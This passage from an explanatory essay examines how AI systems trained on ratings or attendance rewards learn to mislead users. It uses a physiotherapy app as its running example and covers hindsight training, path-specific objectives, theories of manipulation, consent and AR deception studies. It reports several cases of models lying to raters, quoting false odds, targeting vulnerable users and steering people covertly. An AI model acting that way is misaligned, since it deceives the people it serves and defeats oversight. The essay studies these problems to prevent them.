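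This is smallest when $r$ equals $p$, so for any single session the app does best by quoting the true chance. But the quoted chance also affects how many sessions take place. If the true chance is 0.5, an honest app loses 0.25 per session, or 1.5 over the six sessions she needs on average. If the app quotes 0.4 instead, she quits and the app loses nothing, so this objective rewards discouraging her.

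Giving the app an extra point per session to compensate would bring back the attendance problem. If the true chance is 0.3, an app that quotes 0.44 would earn about 0.77 points per session for ten sessions, while an honest app would earn nothing because the patient would quit. The designer should instead score the patient's belief once, against an estimate based on other patients, whether or not she then exercises.

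Even then, the score covers only the beliefs that someone thought to include. An app can score perfectly on the long session and never mention the short one. It could also take up her time with corrections that make no difference to her, such as raising her estimate from 0.48 to 0.5. This would be a form of overjustification.

Some systems will go on learning from ratings, because ratings are cheap to collect and nobody can measure every belief. Lang and colleagues tried to correct for what raters can't see by building the rater's beliefs into the learning algorithm. They simulated four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the correction led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no amount of rating data is enough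 to infer how much the user minds the hiding.

### Judging outcomes in hindsight

Another remedy is to collect ratings later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products. Simulated customers could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did.

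Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs, and collected the rating afterward. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so they give the assistant no reason to lie. In a study with 200 people, those who used the hindsight-trained assistant regretted 23% of their purchases, compared with 64% for ordinary RLHF, though the two groups were about equally satisfied immediately after the conversation. On a scale from −1 to 1, value to the customer averaged 0.43 with hindsight training and −0.16 with ordinary RLHF.

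People in that study who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, so that rating could not show that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a shoulder patient who quits never finds out how she would have done if she had continued. A hindsight objective for her app would need to simulate that outcome.

A patient's judgment in hindsight also depends on luck. A patient who needs $n$ sessions to recover ends up with a total of $20 \times 0.9^n - 10$, which is positive only if she recovers within six sessions. If each session has a 0.3 chance of bringing progress, about 26% of patients recover in that time, so an app that tricked them all into continuing would have some grateful users. If the chance is 0.5, about 34% of patients don't recover in that time, and they may blame an app that advised them well. Averaging over many patients solves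 this problem.

Hindsight also protects people only if the system can't influence what they learn about the outcome. Lang and colleagues describe an AI that manages someone's investments and falsely assures them that the value is rising. A physiotherapy app that both gives advice and measures the shoulder could similarly report false progress, so the measurement used for training should come from someone else.

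The person giving the rating may also have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the MDP so that the person's rewards can change and the AI can influence them. It shows that existing training methods may then reward questionable influence. For example, an app could improve its hindsight ratings by persuading patients to care less about playing tennis again.

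### Penalising influence

A designer could also penalize the app for changing people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that keeping someone as they were is a poor standard, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. For example, a news service fails if it leaves its readers' beliefs unchanged.

In the shoulder example, a simple penalty has the wrong effect. Suppose two patients both believe the chance is 0.3, but the true chance is 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An app that earns a point per session has to raise either belief to just above 0.43, so it incurs the same penalty for both. It gains about ten points by misleading the first patient and six by helping the second. Any penalty large enough to stop it from misleading the first also stops it from helping the second. A smaller penalty leaves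 both patients believing about 0.44, which is wrong for both.

The penalty works better if it measures distance from an acceptable change rather than from no change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts how a recommender would shift users' preferences, defines a set of "safe shifts" and penalises departures from them. In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. The method needs a model of how users choose, and someone has to decide which shifts are safe. For a belief about odds, the natural choice is a shift toward the truth, which makes the penalty another way of rewarding accuracy.

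Shortening the period over which a system plans also limits its influence. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but might if it plans over many. But a short planning period is not enough, because Williams and colleagues' models learned to lie and to target vulnerable users in conversations of only one or two turns.

### Removing the incentive to act through beliefs

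Instead of penalising changes in belief, a designer can stop the system from gaining by them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They draw a diagram of what influences what and look for paths that run from the system's action through the delicate part to its reward. Training then ignores the effects that travel along those paths. For a belief, the score for an action $a$ becomes

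$$R_{\text{path}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,\,b_{\bar a})\big]$$

where $b_{\bar a}$ is what the person would have believed if the system had taken some default action $\bar a$ instead.

In one simulation, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

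Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the system's incentive to change people, but it protects them only if they are also reasonably safe from influence the system exerts without that incentive.

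The method also needs more information than a designer usually has. Someone has to observe the belief at least partly, choose the default, and make the ethical decision about what counts as delicate. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method calculates, so it depends on a simulation or further assumptions.

This approach has a more basic problem for perception-level interventions, because their purpose is to change beliefs. If the score treats the patient's belief as fixed at 0.3 when the truth is 0.5, it does not reward the app for telling her 0.6, but it also does not reward the app for telling her the truth, even though her doubt leads her to quit.

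Combining two of these remedies avoids this. The designer scores the belief for accuracy and scores everything else as if the patient already believed the truth:

$$R = -w\,(b-\hat p)^2 + V(a \mid b=\hat p) - C(a)$$

Here $b$ is what she believes, $\hat p$ is the best estimate of the true chance, $w$ is the weight given to accuracy, $V$ is the value to her of the task as the app has arranged it, and $C$ is the penalty for taking up her time. If the true chance is 0.3, the app gains nothing by quoting 0.5. It can still gain by finding her an easier session. Reducing the effort from 1 to 0.5 would make continuing worth +0.83.

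This is an untested sketch, and it depends on two measurements that the app must not control, her belief and the estimate $\hat p$. If the app asks for her belief straight after quoting a figure, she may repeat the figure. The estimate has to come from patients whose progress someone else measured. If it is wrong, the app will get the highest score for giving every patient the same false belief.

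## Deciding whether an intervention is manipulation

A better objective makes an app less likely to learn harmful messages, but someone still has to judge the messages it sends. To prevent manipulation, Nofshin and colleagues would use their framework only with people who already have a long-term goal, and they would not let the AI change that goal.

### What the condition leaves open

Suppose the shoulder patient values recovery at 10, has five steps to go, and has a 0.3 chance of progress in each session. Continuing is then worth −5.86 to her, so by her own standards she should stop. Her app tells her that only two steps remain and that half of all sessions bring progress. Continuing now looks worth +3.39, and she carries on. The app has falsified the facts she needs to decide whether her goal is worth pursuing, without changing the goal, her patience or her dislike of the exercises.

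The condition made more sense in its original setting, where people perceived the task correctly and the system could change only rewards and the discount factor. Someone with accurate beliefs can at least see what she is giving up to pursue her goal, but she loses that protection once a system can change her beliefs too.

Even in the original setting, it isn't obvious what counts as changing a goal. If an app raises a patient's discount factor, she wants the same recovery as before but cares more about it relative to today's pain. Someone who saw nothing wrong with her old priorities could say the app has changed what she wants.

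The condition therefore rules out only one kind of interference, and a reviewer needs some other way to judge the rest. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), separates two questions that are easy to confuse: which influences are manipulative, and what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about both. Four cases help to show how much the disagreement matters in practice:

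- **Tilt line.** A game exaggerates the tilt of a spacecraft, without saying so, because players underestimate the tilt they see.
- **Step count.** A company's activity tracker shows 40% fewer steps than the wearer took, to make her walk more.
- **Recovery statistics.** An app tells a patient about the three sessions that worked and not about the seven that didn't. Her estimate of the chance rises from 0.3, which is correct, to 0.46, and she continues.
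- **Chatbot.** A chatbot appears to give shoulder patients neutral advice, but its operator has told it to steer them toward one company's programme without saying anything false.

### Influence that people can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence, or it works by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on. The paper contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. Unlike people who give in to a threat, people who have been manipulated can't explain why they acted as they did, so the decision is not fully their own.

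In one example from Susser and colleagues, you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Your friends share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you read them and stay sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though your friends told no lies and helped you do what you thought best. If other friends had openly waved martinis in front of you until you gave in, you would still have made your own decision, although a worse one.

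Susser and colleagues apply the same test to Uber. They consider it clearly manipulative that the company showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. Uber also lined up each driver's next ride before the current one ended. This pressured drivers who might have wanted to stop, but the drivers could see what was happening, so Susser and colleagues don't consider it an obvious case of manipulation.

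Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, doubts that anyone can say how much people must reveal when they influence others. Susser and colleagues answer that a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs doesn't have to explain the psychology behind them, because smokers can work out roughly why the warnings are there. But smokers would have a complaint if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoking. By the same reasoning, a physiotherapy app needn't explain why people respond to charts, but it shouldn't present something as a progress report if the real purpose is to keep patients subscribed.

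The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the example of Janice, whose father doesn't want her to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she knows exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone in her position was coerced if she couldn't resist, and simply acted on a bad reason if she could.

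Klenk rejects this reply but admits it has some force. If Janice goes along with an open influence willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. The dispute affects apps that send messages like "Your physiotherapist will be disappointed." Such a message hides nothing, so a reviewer who looked only for hidden influence would approve it.

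All four cases involve hidden influence, but the tilt line is the least clear case of manipulation. Players assume that a gauge shows the real angle, and the unlabelled line does not. Susser and colleagues say that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation, which makes the line manipulative. But they call a small change to how a choice is presented manipulative if it is hidden and also exploits a weakness. The line's influence is hidden, but it compensates for a weakness instead of exploiting one.

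### Influence that leaves people in error

Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, concerns the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. It sets out three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions.

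Supporters of this approach disagree about how to judge what counts as a fault. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own standard, while others use an objective one. Suppose an app tells patients that sessions have a 0.5 chance of working because its designer sincerely believes this, but the true chance is 0.3. By Noggle's standard, the designer made a mistake but didn't manipulate anyone. The patients may have a stronger complaint under the objective standard, so a reviewer has to check whether the figure is accurate as well as the designer's motive.

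Nagging and emotional blackmail are a problem for this account because they can work on someone whose beliefs are all true. In 2025, Noggle replied that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This explanation fits a patient who gives in to an app's tenth reminder and exercises on a day when she knows she should rest. It fits less well if she sensibly decides that ten minutes of exercise is worth doing to stop the reminders.

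Susser and colleagues object that the friends with the articles manipulated you even though they brought you closer to the ideals. A defender could answer that the friends did leave you with a false belief, that the articles had turned up by chance.

On Noggle's account, the tracker manipulates its wearer because it gives her a false belief about how far she has walked. The recovery statistics make the patient overestimate her chances, and the operator relies on patients believing the chatbot's advice is neutral. The tilt line probably isn't manipulative, because it is meant to make players' beliefs about the tilt more accurate. But if it stops helping once players learn about the exaggeration, the designer is relying on their false belief that the line is accurate.

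### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk thinks an influencer manipulates someone by trying to influence them without caring whether the method reveals reasons to do what the influencer wants. The manipulator may use a lie, a guilt trip or a fact, whichever works.

Klenk originally called this carelessness. Some readers objected that many manipulators plan every detail. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced the word with "indifference" to avoid suggesting that manipulators are lazy. A manipulator can plan the effect carefully while being indifferent to whether the other person has a good reason to act.

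This account is easier to apply to software than one that requires human-like intention. Nobody told the attendance app described earlier to mislead patients, but its training included no check on whether the odds it quoted gave them a good reason to come back.

The account can also count a true and helpful message as manipulation. Suppose a patient's sessions have a 0.5 chance of working, and the attendance app happens to quote her that figure. She is better off for believing it, but the app would have quoted it even if it were false. An app rewarded for accurate beliefs could send her the same message without being indifferent to her reasons. To tell the two apps apart, a reviewer has to check what each was trained to do and which messages it rejected.

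The account may count too many things as manipulation. People dress up for job interviews to make an impression, even though one smart outfit is little evidence of what they are like at work, and few would call this manipulation. One could reply that it is manipulation, but harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. If so, finding that an app manipulates people doesn't show that it wrongs them.

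On Klenk's account, the tracker, the selective statistics and the chatbot are all manipulative if their designers chose them only for their effect. The tilt line isn't manipulative, because the craft's tilt is the player's reason for firing an engine, and the assistant chooses whichever display gives her the most accurate idea of it.

### Influence that serves people's own goals

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Sunstein defend much of the influence that is suspect under these accounts. They call it nudging, which means presenting a choice in a way that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. Nudging is a form of paternalism because it influences people's choices to make them better off, as they themselves judge it. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein add that a government shouldn't use a nudge it would be unwilling to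 defend in public.

Defenders of nudging point out that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and patients are more likely to agree when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. They argue that if every arrangement influences people, we may as well choose one that helps them.

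Even if some influence is unavoidable, that doesn't excuse every instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. A defender of nudging can reply that Jones meant to harm his rival, whereas a nudge is supposed to help. But this reply relies on the benefit, not on the claim that influence is unavoidable. That claim is also weaker for some displays than for others. An app has to choose some scale for its charts, but it doesn't have to reduce the step count it shows by 40%.

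It is also unclear when people should judge whether an intervention has left them better off, because an intervention that changes their beliefs may also change how they judge it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what influence they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that this doesn't remove the need for value judgements, and that a company may not want to act on the answers.

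Influence can be objectionable even when it supports someone's own decision. In another example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Irving may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it but other considerations can outweigh that. According to Massimo Renzo, the manipulation counts against Irving's act because he serves Tonya's goal without treating her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Renzo's point applies equally to an app that satisfies Nofshin and colleagues' condition.

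The recovery statistics show how tempting this kind of paternalism can be. In a variant of the case, each session has a 0.5 chance of working, which the app knows from other patients. The patient believes the chance is 0.3, as firmly as if she had seen three sessions in ten succeed. She then does ten more sessions, and five of them work.

| What the app reports | What she has now seen | Her estimate | What she does |
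|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sessions | 8 successes in 20 | 0.40 | Quits |
| Only three of the successes | 6 successes in 13 | 0.46 | Continues |

She continues only if her estimate is above 0.43. The selective report brings her estimate closer to the truth and leads her to continue, which is the better choice because it is worth +0.95 to her. If these were the only two reports, someone who cared only about her goals would choose the selective one. But the app could also tell her how often sessions work for similar patients, which might persuade her without misleading her about her own record.

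By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, the tilt line is acceptable if players want help landing the craft. Deflating the step count isn't, because people who saw deflated counts in the trial described earlier felt worse and walked no more than before. The patient ends up worse off in the original version of the statistics case, where the chance is 0.3. The chatbot might steer some patients to the programme they would have chosen anyway, but its operator would have trouble defending the secret instruction in public.

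### Power over what people perceive

Some critics object to the power to shape people's choices, however well someone uses it. Susser and colleagues quote Jeremy Waldron, who asks what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices for their own good, even if the others are right about what that good is. They also quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. The objection can be made more general with Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A company whose app controls everything a patient sees of her recovery is in a similar position to the master. Every chart so far may have been accurate, but the company could start leaving out the bad weeks tomorrow and she wouldn't know.

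Anyone who informs other people has some of this power, including a physiotherapist who measures a shoulder, so having it can't always be wrong. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that the wrongness of manipulation has little to do with autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. In her view, manipulated people still choose for themselves, and manipulation is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation* similarly argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

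Susser and colleagues have a demanding idea of autonomy. They hold that autonomous people can think a decision through and could, if asked, give reasons for it that they endorse as their own. Hidden influence interferes with both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reply to Buss. False beliefs may leave people able to choose their goals but less able to achieve them, which could also count as a loss of autonomy.

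The objection is most plausible when it is aimed at power that nobody can check. A patient who doubts her physiotherapist can ask another one to measure her shoulder. An app's designer can give her a similar safeguard by letting her see the raw measurements, compare them with someone else's and turn off any alterations. The tilt line would pass if players could do the same. The other three cases would fail as described, because each depends on keeping people from checking.

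### Four axes for AI systems

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues instead describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes and discuss how to measure each.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Designers can look for this incentive by drawing a path diagram, as Farquhar and colleagues do. Finding an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never act on it. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive, for example because it has learned to imitate manipulative text.

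Carroll and colleagues use **intent** to separate systematic patterns from accidents. They apply the word to behaviour that makes sense as part of a plan, without implying that the system has a mind. One way to test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts. For example, if an app's praise keeps simulated patients exercising, engineers could change the simulation so that praise drives them away, then see whether the app switches to something else.

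**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest test is to ask them, but they may misunderstand how the system works, and they tend to say yes when asked whether something has influenced them.

By one definition, a system's action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Applying this definition requires judging which changes in a person are good. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm to a person's reasoning, which they think manipulation always causes, from harmful results, which it may or may not have.

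Carroll and colleagues don't combine the axes into a single definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use a definition based on incentives, intent and covertness, but not harm. They warn that covertness can be a poor guide in cases such as guilt trips.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt line | To make the player's belief accurate | Yes, it chooses the display for its effect on her belief | High without a label | None expected while she misreads the tilt |
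| Step count | None in the software | None in the software | High | Likely, given the trial |
| Recovery statistics | Yes, if the app earns points for attendance | Yes, if it changes its selection to keep her attending | High | Yes, if the true chance is 0.3 |
| Chatbot | Perhaps none from training | Yes, if it steers patients consistently | High | Depends on the programme |

The tracker is the clearest deception of the four, yet it has neither an incentive nor an intent, because it only multiplies the true count by 0.6. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on manipulation that designers didn't intend, so anyone using their axes to review a whole product should ask about the company's incentives and intentions as well as the software's. This also applies to the chatbot, because its goal comes from its operator's instructions.

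### Where the verdicts part

The table below uses the original version of the recovery statistics, in which the true chance is 0.3. The three accounts in its middle rows define manipulation. The last two rows cover the separate question of whether the influence is acceptable.

| Test | Tilt line | Step count | Recovery statistics | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal stays the same | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
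| Hidden influence | Manipulation, on the strict definition | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Faulty state of mind | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Indifference to reasons | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Serves the person's own goals | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable while the instruction is secret |
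| Objection to unchecked power | Unacceptable unless players can check it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

All four cases pass the goal-preservation condition, including three that fail every other test. A reviewer can reject those three without deciding which definition of manipulation is right. The reviewer also doesn't need to prove that any particular user was manipulated, which would require evidence about what that user believed and why. Susser and colleagues recommend judging the practice instead, by asking whether the designer tried to conceal the influence, exploit a weakness or target individuals.

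The accounts disagree about the tilt line and about the version of the recovery statistics in which the true chance is 0.5. In that version, the influence is hidden, but it makes the patient's estimate more accurate and serves her goal. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that led someone to suspect manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. A reviewer can often also have the designer remove the feature.

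For the tilt line, the feature is secrecy, so the designer could label the line as exaggerated and test it again. If players do just as well, there is no reason to keep the exaggeration secret, and the accounts no longer disagree. If the benefit disappears, it depended on players not knowing about the exaggeration, and the reviewer should treat the unlabelled line as manipulation that needs a justification. For the recovery statistics, the feature is selection, and the app can instead show a full record and the results of similar patients.

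Sometimes the reviewer can't tell why a system sent a message. An app that correctly tells a patient her chance is 0.5 may be trying to inform her or to keep her attending. The reviewer should then ask for the system's objective and test the system on simulated patients whose true chance is 0.3. If it still quotes 0.5, the figure doesn't depend on the patient's true chance.

When no redesign removes the disagreement, it is safer to treat an objection under any account as a reason against the intervention. The reviewer shouldn't settle the matter by counting the accounts on each side, because a player who discovers that the line was exaggerated won't be reassured to hear that only one definition in three counts it as manipulation. It is also safer to require the designer to show that the benefit outweighs the objection and that an open version has been tried and failed.

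## Getting consent and disclosing what was changed

Labeling the tilt line as exaggerated makes the intervention more open, but doesn't give players enough information to consent to it. To consent to a change in their perceived model, people need to know which belief the system targets, in which direction, by what means and for whose benefit.

| What she needs to know | Exaggerated tilt line | App that reports only successful sessions |
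|---|---|---|
| Which belief | How far the craft is tilted | The chance that a session works |
| Direction | Toward a larger angle, because players underestimate it | Upward, whatever the true chance is |
| Means | The line shows about twice the real angle | The app leaves out the sessions that failed |
| Whose benefit | The player's | The company's, and only sometimes the patient's |

A player could read the middle column and still want the line. A patient who read the last column would stop trusting the app's figures, so the app would lose its effect if its makers described it honestly. Writing this description before building anything is an easy way to find interventions that only work if people don't know what was changed.

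A notice that an app "uses AI to personalise your experience" answers none of the four questions. Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, an informed decision includes knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. By that standard, the patient who has never heard of the short session can't make an informed decision about the long one, even if she knows exactly how the app tries to influence her.

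### Asking each time, asking once or telling people afterwards

Asking before every intervention gives people the most control, since a patient can accept a chart and refuse a pep talk. But an app that spent 20 seconds asking permission for each daily message would take up 28 minutes of a patient's time over twelve weeks, and many patients would soon agree without reading. Asking each time is also impossible for the tilt line, which changes continuously. Individual requests are better suited to rare interventions with large consequences, such as a new way of presenting the odds before a patient decides on surgery.

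Telling people exactly what was changed can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the player who reads a 10-degree line as 5 degrees learns that the line doubles the angle, and halves her reading to compensate. When the craft tilts by 5 degrees, she believes it tilts by 2.5, the same as she would with an accurate line.

Advance consent to a type of intervention avoids some of this. Volunteers in drug trials already agree that they may be given a placebo without being told when. Some researchers go further and use authorised deception, in which they warn volunteers that the study will mislead them but don't say how. Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested this in 2010 and found that the warning did not change the size of the placebo effect on experimentally induced pain. People can therefore agree to a deception without weakening its effect, at least in a short laboratory study.

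The agreement needs to limit what the system can change, by how much and when. For example, a player might accept a line that exaggerates the tilt by up to a factor of two during play, until she turns it off. A broader agreement, such as "We may adjust what you see to help you", would also permit an understated step count. The designer should ask again if the purpose or size of the alteration changes.

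Advance consent is much weaker when the altered belief is one the person needs to decide whether to take part. If a patient authorises an app to overstate her odds, she no longer has the accurate odds she needs to judge whether to continue or whether she was right to agree.

Researchers disclose an intervention afterwards because doing so preserves its effect. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) told volunteers that they were evaluating headset apps, then revealed at the end that the apps had been misleading them. An ethics board had approved the study, volunteers could leave at any time, and an experimenter walked beside them. Commercial apps rarely offer these protections, and their users have not volunteered for an experiment.

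Telling someone afterwards what was changed isn't consent, because she has already acted. It also may not restore her earlier belief. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false feedback on how well they had done at a judgement task, then told them it was false. People who had received good feedback still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad feedback. Explaining that such impressions tend to survive a correction reduced this difference much more than the correction alone. A company that tells a wearer it showed her a false step count should therefore explain how the count may have affected her opinion of her fitness, and give her the true record.

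### Whether nudges survive disclosure

Much of the research on disclosure concerns defaults, the options people get if they don't choose another. Defaults can strongly influence what people choose. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated their average effect at 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak. The form had a preselected answer, or default. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose and others afterwards, when they could still revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups. In a 2018 laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, a default amount raised contributions to reducing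 carbon emissions. Telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change the effect.

These results don't rule out that disclosure weakens an intervention's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need about 1,570 people with disclosure and as many without it.

The effect being disclosed may also be smaller than published estimates. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of all kinds of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year, correcting for publication bias, and got 0.04, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.14. Some nudges may still work well, since the average combines very different interventions, but a designer should check that an undisclosed version works before worrying that disclosure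 will weaken it.

People may be unable to resist a nudge even when they have been told about it. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar ran seven experiments on disclosed defaults, published in 2016. People considered the defaults fairer when companies disclosed them, but were no better at resisting them, because they didn't know how to counteract the influence. Asking people to state reasons for preferring each option reduced the defaults' influence. This suggests that an app that favours continuing should tell the patient so and also ask her what she thinks of both continuing and stopping.

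Defaults are an imperfect guide to perception-level interventions, because a default can work through inertia even if nobody believes anything false, while an inflated step count works only if the wearer believes it. Disclosure should therefore weaken the effect of an accurate chart only a little, but that of a false figure a great deal. Open-label placebos are a partial exception, because they helped some patients who knew what they were taking.

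### When generated objects look real

Consent is hardest to get in augmented reality, which adds computer-generated images and sounds to a person's surroundings, because the person may not notice that there is anything to consent to. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) distinguishes annotating someone's view from altering their model of reality. An arrow floating in smart glasses is an annotation because the wearer knows it isn't part of the street, whereas a virtual barrier that the wearer mistakes for a real one alters their model of the street.

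The difference depends on what psychologists call distal attribution, in which the brain assigns a sensation to something out in the world. Rosenberg's example is a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud. The sensation reaches her through the stick, but she perceives soft ground and adjusts her step. Virtual objects can become part of someone's surroundings in the same way if they stay in place, respond naturally to touch and to real objects, and keep sight, sound and touch in sync. In early experiments, a delay of 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. Objects don't need to be very detailed. For example, a dimly lit table still seems real until someone's leg passes through it.

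Rosenberg proposes that virtual advertisements should look visibly different from real objects, for example by glowing, and that virtual salespeople should name their sponsor. Rosenberg also calls for a ban on systems that track a person's reactions in real time and adjust their tactics to persuade that person. These are policy arguments, and the paper does not test how well the protections would work.

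Wang and colleagues studied this confusion in 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows the wearer's surroundings on internal screens. Each person did four ordinary tasks while apps added misleading virtual content.

| Task | What the app added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Copies of real blocks | 22 people took at least one copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Decorations that disguised containers | 22 gave up on using the bin, 17 the cup and 7 the file tray |
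| Choosing between identical products | Logos, patterns and slogans | The additions influenced 22 or 23 people for each pair of products |
| Walking between tables | Obstacles | 23 people walked around at least one |

Only three people mistook the obstacles for physical ones. The other 20 who walked around them knew they were virtual, but some worried that something real might be behind them, and a detour took little effort. Some shoppers also relied on logos they knew to be fake. An annotation can therefore change behaviour as effectively as an illusion, so marking an object as virtual may ensure that people know it is virtual without removing its influence.

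A marker can still leave people with a new mistaken belief. Eleven people noticed that the flowers on the bin were virtual, then assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual and never looked for a real bin underneath. A useful disclosure would have identified the real object. Likewise, for the tilt line, the true angle is more informative than the label "exaggerated".

The study had no comparison group without misleading content, so its percentages don't measure how much the content changed behaviour. The shopping results also count people who mentioned the additions when explaining their choice, whichever product they chose. For the T-shirts, 19 of 26 people were drawn to the better-known logo, but if the shirts had been identical, about 13 would have chosen each one by chance. The purchases were hypothetical. The volunteers thought they were testing apps, so they had reason to blame oddities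 on software faults, and none of them suspected an attack at first.

Self-reports would be a poor way to monitor this kind of influence, because people rated the misleading shopping and walking apps as more plausible and easier to use than the other two. Wang and colleagues recommend that headsets record whether each object is real or generated, and let wearers switch to a view without the app's additions. The headset's operating system would have to provide that view, since a misleading app could falsify a view it provided itself.

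Software may be able to detect some misleading additions. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, collected 452 pairs of videos from 202 scenes, each pair showing a scene with and without virtual content. In one scene, an addition changed the number on a road sign, and in another, a virtual arrow pointed away from a hospital's emergency room. Their system reads any text in both versions and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the addition changes the scene's meaning. It was right 88.94% of the time.

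The system took about seven seconds to reach an answer, long enough for someone to walk ten metres. False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use. If one virtual object in 100 were misleading, and the system correctly judged 89% of misleading objects and the same share of harmless ones, only about one warning in 13 would be justified. Comparing two videos also can't show whether the wearer agreed to the change, so a detector might flag an exaggerated horizon that a pilot had asked for.

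### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
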